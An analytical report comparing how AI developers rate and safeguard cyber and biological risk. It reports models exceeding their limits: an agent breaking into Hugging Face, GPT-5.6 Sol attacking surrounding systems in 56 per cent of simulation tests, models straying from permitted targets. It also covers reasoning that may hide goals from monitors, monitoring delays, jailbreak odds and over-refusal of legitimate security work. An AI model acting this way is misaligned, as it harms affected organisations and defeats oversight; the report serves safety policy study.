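The ranking depends on probability, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier illustration about skilled labour, agents raised the annual harm from intrusions from $1 billion to $10 billion. If a biological attack killed a million people, and each death counted as $10 million of harm, the total would be $10 trillion. AI would then add an average of $9 billion of harm a year, the same increase as from intrusions, if it raised the annual chance of such an attack by 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100.

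If AI adds more than that to the annual chance, biology is the greater risk by this measure. No existing study can estimate such a small probability with any confidence. Many people would also put more weight on preventing a million deaths than the average suggests, because a society can absorb thousands of separate business losses much more easily than one disaster of that size.

Most of the losses in the largest known cyberattacks were financial, and the companies went back to work. Some cyberattacks do permanent harm, since stolen valve designs can't be made secret again and an attack on a hospital can kill. Chemical weapons fall somewhere between cyberattacks and biological weapons, because they can kill many people at once but the victims can't infect anyone else. This ordering is consistent with OpenAI's decision to put biological tests first on the grounds that biological threats are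 potentially more severe.

### Materials and tracing

A would-be biological attacker needs materials, equipment, a place to work and enough manual skill to keep cells or organisms alive. Each failure can set the work back by days or weeks. A model can explain what went wrong, but it can't do the lab work unless someone connects it to automated equipment. A cyber attacker who wants to try Norcote again can simply start one or even a hundred more copies of the agent.

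Physical requirements also give people outside AI companies a chance to intervene. For example, firms that sell made-to-order DNA can check what customers order. That protection may be weakening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on computer-based tasks that included evading such checks. Even so, a biological attacker still faces several obstacles after getting a model's answer, while a cyber attacker may face only the victim's defences.

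Attribution is difficult in both fields. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI did not close its investigation until 2010. The American and British governments took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack. An AI developer may be able to identify a cyber attacker much faster, because an agent running on the developer's servers leaves a record of each action, whereas a person who asks about biology and then goes into a laboratory leaves a record only of the questions. The developer loses this advantage if the cyber attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

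### How developers test for biological risk

Testers can run a whole intrusion on a cyber range, although imperfectly. Because nobody can responsibly run a whole biological attack as a test, developers infer biological risk from separate evidence, such as knowledge tests, exercises in troubleshooting failed experiments, and trials that measure uplift.

Meta's report on Muse Spark shows how much this affects the ratings. Meta found that the model performed substantially above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On steps that might hold back a real attacker, it scored 50 per cent for the biological steps, 67 per cent for the chemical ones and 92 per cent for carrying out an operation. One of the open-weight comparison models scored 56 per cent on the biological steps.

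Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark could contribute substantially to a chemical or biological threat scenario, and rated it "high risk" before safeguards. It rated the model "moderate or lower" in cyber. One reason for the difference is that Muse Spark was weaker than its competitors at hacking. Another is that the cyber tests included long attack scenarios, which the model failed completely. Realistic tests like these can show that a model lacks an ability. In biology, models now score too high on quizzes for the results to rule out a risk, and laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release.

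Trials with human participants have given mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts in 2024, and no evidence of it in a laboratory study of eight people in 2025. But in a trial of two later Claude models, participants did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Sonnet 4. In another study, 57 novices using AI on computer-based biology tasks were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

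The paper's own trial was far larger, with 527 teams of people posing as attackers and 67 specialists who judged their work without knowing which teams had used AI. The uplift was below the paper's danger threshold overall, but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biology was the least concerning. OpenAI puts biology first because of the severity of an attack, while the trial measured how much AI helped, so the two don't conflict.

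A model's measured risk also depends on what it is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better than Kimi K3 did. The trial involved only one virus and no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Because people can already use Kimi K3, this comparison measures only what Beam adds. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a model could cross it without adding anything to what Kimi K3 already provides.

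### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, who published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

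Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to use. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, though that difference fell just short of significance. They succeeded about six days sooner on average. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

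After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a small hindrance or a substantial help, but an effect much above 2.6 times looks unlikely for these participants and models.

Participants' habits help explain why the benefit was modest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Handling cells may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

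The trial's main weakness is that few people completed the core sequence. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to do so. With the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

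Other features could make the trial misleading in either direction. Participants had a stocked laboratory, worked on separate tasks and assembled DNA in a simplified way, so success would not show that they could make a weapon alone. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and models have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, one of their two funders, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

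The participants also differed from some of the people developers worry about. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The trial showed no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but it tested this only for growing cells, and it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work. It therefore provides little evidence about the experts in CB 2 and CB 3.

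In biology, tests found 4.16 times the accuracy on computer tasks but no clear gain in the laboratory. Success on a computer leaves most of the physical work undone. Most of the work in a network intrusion, by contrast, happens on a computer, so a computer-based test can reproduce it much more closely. However, most cyber tests leave out the defenders.

### Why the safeguards differ

Refusing to answer is a sensible safeguard for many questions about weapons. Few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot how to produce a nerve agent, and those who do can usually turn to colleagues and institutions. Refusals can still hinder legitimate research, because vaccine research and weapons research share a lot of biology, but developers can often refuse the most dangerous requests without blocking much ordinary science.

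Meta makes refusal part of its test for releasing a model that would otherwise be high-risk in biology. In one example, the system must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40 per cent when testers use typical methods of getting round the system's safeguards. This second threshold is low, since a system could meet it and still give unsafe answers up to 60 per cent of the time.

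Muse Spark refused 98 per cent of BioTIER requests, well above the basic requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95 per cent, GPT-5.4 75 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59 per cent. The comparison favours Meta because it tested its own finished product but reached the other models through APIs, which may lack some of the protections in their consumer apps.

The same approach causes more trouble in cybersecurity. Suppose Norcote's security team asks an agent to check whether an intruder could get from a sales laptop to the login system. An intruder might send exactly the same request, and the wording alone can't establish who is asking or whether they have permission. If the model refuses, the team loses a way of finding the weakness before an intruder does. Hugging Face's investigators had a similar problem when commercial models refused to analyse records of the attack on the company.

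Meta's figures show how safeguards can block legitimate security work. Muse Spark alone refused 11 per cent of harmless security questions in chat and 4.3 per cent of harmless tasks for agents. With the extra protections in the fast version of the Meta AI app, those rates rose to 30.3 and 34.7 per cent. Wrong refusals on a general test fell from 8 to 5.1 per cent, so the app had not become more cautious about everything. A Norcote administrator using the app could expect it to refuse about three in ten legitimate security questions.

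For this reason, Meta commits in its framework to reducing excessive blocking in cyber, offering sensitive capabilities to trusted customers, and studying whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Cyber, which is available to vetted customers for authorised security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026). Thousands of organisations have a legitimate use for a model that finds and exploits flaws. A model designed to make dangerous pathogens would have far fewer legitimate customers, and a single dishonest customer could do much more harm.

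Refusals and vetting stop working once someone can download a model and remove its safeguards. A biological attacker would still need a laboratory, but a cyber attacker would already have most of what they needed. Open release therefore removes a larger share of the protection against cyberattacks than against biological ones, even though the worst biological attack would be far deadlier.

### When models reached the levels

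OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and in cyber in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so both times as a precaution, without firm proof that the model had crossed the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber and described it as the first model it had placed at that level, which implies that it had not yet rated any model Critical in biology.

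Software that finds and exploits flaws can meet OpenAI's Critical level in cyber, and a company can test for that directly. The Critical level in biology requires either a new kind of threat or a model that can run a laboratory by itself, both of which are harder to achieve and test. The dates above therefore don't show that cyber became more dangerous than biology in 2026.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones, a distinction much like OpenAI's. These labels don't match Meta's. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the highest threshold, although it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

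### Whether the two deserve equal rank

The main argument for ranking cyber below chemical and biological weapons is severity. Even the costliest cyberattacks have done limited damage that their victims could mostly repair, while a contagious agent could kill people in every country. Many attackers also have a reason to limit the damage, because they want a ransom and need the victim's computers to keep some value.

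Few people seem to have argued outright for ranking cyber below chemical and biological weapons, but some come close. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes as long as the developer can withdraw the model. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic promised only further investigation of cyber operations. In practice, this ranked cyber lower, though Anthropic did not say that the harm would be smaller.

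Meta and OpenAI most clearly rank cyber risks equally with chemical and biological risks. Meta listed both among its "most urgent" outcomes in 2025, and OpenAI tracks both with the same two levels and the same definition of severe harm. California's law also applies the same casualty and financial threshold to both. Equal ranking is easier to defend now than in 2025, because AI agents have since broken into real companies and criminals have used them in repeated thefts. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

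Cyber capabilities could also make a biological attack more likely, because a model that got past its developer's safeguards could weaken the protections against biological misuse. This argument applies much less to attacks on companies like Norcote than to attacks on AI developers.

Much of the disagreement comes from using a single ranking for both urgency and severity. Automated compromise is more urgent because it is already happening and developers can measure their progress against it. Biological weapons have worse outcomes and leave less room for mistakes. A developer could reasonably assign more staff to cyber this year and still withhold a model rated Critical in biology from vetted customers, even though OpenAI has given such customers a model rated Critical in cyber.

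## What the thresholds require, and what developers did when models reached them

OpenAI's framework does not ban models rated Critical, so the company could offer one to customers. A developer can proceed with a model if it meets the conditions set for that model's rating. These conditions differ between companies, and Meta has loosened its own since 2025.

### What each level demands

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model rated Critical. It would not release a model rated High, but it committed to reducing the risk to a moderate level, at which point it could release the model.

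The 2026 framework puts more emphasis on continuing development and release. Meta can release a High or Critical model once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". It can continue developing a Critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere, the framework sets a stricter condition, requiring safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before development continues. Since Meta doesn't define "acceptable", the two conditions could lead to different decisions.

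OpenAI's 2025 framework sets more specific duties for each level. For a High cyber model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not include that standard, so the conditions for resuming development were not yet written. This clause requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, which is easier than building them, although another passage requires working safeguards during the development of any Critical model.

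| Framework | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Do not release; reduce the risk | Stop development |
| Meta, 2026 | Release only with validated safeguards | Release only with validated safeguards; continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Secure the model during development; add safeguards before release and before wide internal use | Halt development until the company has specified safeguards; keep safeguards in place during development |

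### From High to Critical in seven months

Before any model reached the High level, OpenAI was already describing it more loosely than the framework does. In December 2025, OpenAI described High as the ability to build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework gives automation as its example of how a model could help an attacker at this level, but the December description also covers a model that gives an attacker capable advice.

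In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. By July, the level extended beyond the company's strongest products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the cheapest.

Within a month, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

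On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. The company also said it would revise its framework.

The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with its strongest cyber functions restricted.

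OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. It continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls while it decided whether the model was Critical, and by the time it gave the rating, it believed the safeguards were adequate. This may be consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified what a Critical model needs. But an outsider who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected more than a partial pause.

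It is also unclear how much of the pause was due to the threshold. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the breach of Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The breach and the Astra results came within weeks of each other, and either would have been a good reason to tighten security.

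### The evidence for Astra's rating

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws on which the leading American models had averaged 76.2 per cent. Because Astra might have seen solutions to these during training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra exploited these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

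In expert-led assessments, Astra then attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working exploits.

This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't cover everything in the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, whereas OpenAI described expert assessments of one browser and one operating system. The threshold also requires a model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI's summary describes a model that doesn't need a person to guide each step, which would still allow occasional help. Experts led the assessments, so it matters how much they contributed, but OpenAI did not explain this.

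OpenAI did not report an attack on a whole company either, and did not need to, because Astra qualified through the framework's zero-day route.

| Model | Cyber rating | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High | Released it |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Moderate or lower | Released it in the Meta AI app |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | Treated as High | Released them |
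| GPT-5.6 Cyber, August 2026 | High | Offered it to vetted customers |
| Astra, September 2026 | Critical | Released it with its strongest cyber functions restricted |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Critical | Offered it to a small group of vetted customers |

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a developer checks who a customer is and what work they have permission to do, then removes some restrictions for that customer. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cyber filters, while Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6 Cyber for more advanced work, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable.

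OpenAI announced these tiers three days after it delayed Astra. The Next Web argues that this only looked like a reversal. GPT-5.6 Cyber was less restricted than the public models, but it had a lower rating than Astra and only vetted customers could use it.

The tiers can differ greatly. On one test of exploiting flaws remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). A security team with the wrong tier might therefore get no help from a model that could do the work.

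Norcote's five-person team would probably not apply to Daybreak directly. Axios reports that OpenAI allows companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike to build the models into security products and services, so Norcote could benefit through a supplier. This spreads the defensive benefits, but OpenAI then depends on the supplier to notice a dishonest customer. Vetting also cannot stop someone who steals an approved customer's login, or an employee of an approved customer who attacks a former employer.

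### Misuse classifiers and refusals

A misuse classifier is a separate program that checks a model's work for signs of an attack. It can block a request or alert the developer's staff. OpenAI also uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as it writes. These run on every fragment of text and pass suspicious cases to slower systems that use more computing power and can review the whole sequence of actions.

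If attacks are rare, even a good classifier will mostly flag legitimate requests. Suppose that 100 out of a million security requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious requests and nearly 20,000 legitimate ones, or about 210 false alarms for every attack caught. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but then more attacks get through.

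OpenAI accepted that Astra's safeguards would raise many false alarms. It warned in *Path to Astra* that they might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cyber functions.

The model's own refusals are another safeguard. OpenAI reported that in tests where people tried to get round the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If five such attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals about 36 per cent of the time. The attacker would then also have to get past the classifiers, and could lose the account in the process.

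### Protecting the weights and watching the model

Anyone who stole a model's weights could escape all of these restrictions, so developers encrypt the weights, limit which employees can access them and watch for unusual copying. OpenAI strengthened its protections for weights when it first suspected that Astra was Critical. At the Critical level, Meta promises heightened access controls as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows it to decide that stronger protection costs too much. Meta also acknowledges that the necessary security could make normal development impossible, because the people building a model need access to it.

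Other safeguards target the model itself. OpenAI says that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, whereas Astra never did. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted targets in 99.93 per cent of tests without special instructions, up from 94.49 per cent for its predecessor. At those rates, the newer model would attack something it shouldn't about once in 1,200 tests, and the older one about 66 times. Even a single lapse could start another breach.

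OpenAI also relies on monitoring in case training fails. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under the procedure of August 2026, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity during training or testing. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore act for up to an hour after detection, longer than the forty-minute theft in the earlier Norcote example. For the released version of Astra, OpenAI uses monitors that can stop a task automatically.

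Some of this monitoring depends on the reasoning that models write out before they act. Forlini points out that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that a model learns to hide its intentions in this reasoning.

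By November, OpenAI no longer wanted to rely on any one of these measures alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access and having teams of OpenAI's strongest models test whether the isolation holds.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic restricted a model for its cyber abilities before OpenAI rated any model Critical. *OpenAI's new security model is for 'critical cyber defenders' only* (Hart, 2026) compares OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5-Cyber with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which also went first to "trusted" organisations. In June 2026, Anthropic gave one underlying model two sets of safeguards, under the names Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This lets a developer keep the stricter safeguards for most customers without training a second model. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained no cyber threshold, so the company's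 caution with Mythos Preview does not seem to have come from a long-standing rule like OpenAI's.

Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber abilities "moderate or lower", so it did not need to restrict the model because of them. It still monitored users for cyber misuse as an extra precaution, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The report also cites the model's refusals in support of the rating, which is slightly odd because Meta's framework bases ratings on what a model can do before safeguards. The low test scores probably justified the rating on their own.

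Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had reached an early-warning level for cyber uplift but not the threshold itself. Google has released stronger models since, so this finding is weak evidence about its current models.

### Whether the thresholds had any force

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence that thresholds can make a company do something expensive. It paused training, delayed its most advanced model and rebuilt parts of its research systems. Forlini describes the pause as the company's first over safety. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers, such as running models during a training run.

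The breach caused some of these losses, and OpenAI might have accepted them even without a framework. The threshold's own effect is clearest in the restrictions on Astra's release. OpenAI could have sold the full cyber functions to everyone, as its customers would have liked, but its framework required it to show that it had sufficiently reduced the risk. It later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra as well because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That delay was also costly, but it isn't clear that the cyber threshold in particular caused it.

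A more sceptical view is that companies rewrite their thresholds once models get close to them. OpenAI announced the revision of its framework eleven days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical. Axios reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, and that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. By 18 November, OpenAI had described new procedures, including "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). It had apparently not published a new framework, so there was no new cyber threshold to compare with the old one.

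Accounts also conflict over who looks after the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before Astra reached the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI applied the 2025 wording to Astra and gave the model the highest rating, when it could have waited for a more convenient definition, so the charge that it moved the threshold does not fit well. Some revision was also inevitable, because the framework had left the Critical standard blank. The better criticism is that OpenAI had about sixteen months to write that standard and did so only when a model was nearly ready, so it had to decide what was safe enough while its own product was waiting.

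In April 2026, Meta made its main cyber category easier for a model to reach, which is the opposite of what the sceptical view predicts. But it also replaced "stop development" with conditions for continuing, in the same month that it released Muse Spark. These changes did not affect Muse Spark's cyber rating, because the model scored zero on long attack scenarios and would have fallen well short of the 2025 category too. They will matter more when Meta has a model that can complete such scenarios.

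### Companies that grade their own models

At Meta and OpenAI, the people who decide whether a model is dangerous are also responsible for the product. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk can assign a model's risk rating and approve its release, and the director works under the Chief AI Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

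The standard developers apply leaves them a lot of freedom. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI used a test it had written itself, which does not define what counts as sufficient, to decide that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

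OpenAI has not graded itself leniently on cybersecurity so far. It treated several models as High without proof that they had reached that level, and it publicised its suspicions about Astra before it had finished testing. However, a high rating can also help a company sell security models, because customers can take "Critical" as a sign that the product is very good at finding flaws. The more worrying conflict of interest concerns the safeguards, because a company loses little by rating its model severely if it can also decide for itself that its safeguards are good enough.

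Outside testing partly answers this objection. Readers can check developers' claims about what their models can do against AISI's published results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Apollo Research examined Muse Spark for Meta and reported that the model recognised tests at a high rate, an unflattering result. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested OpenAI's cyber models in a mock power plant, where GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown flaws in engineering software. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards.

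None of these testers assigned a rating, and neither company's framework lets an outsider block a release. Testers also depend on the developer for access. To judge whether safeguards work, they would need to see what the classifiers missed and what the model did inside the company, as well as its cyber range scores. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research records of that kind only after its agents broke into Hugging Face.
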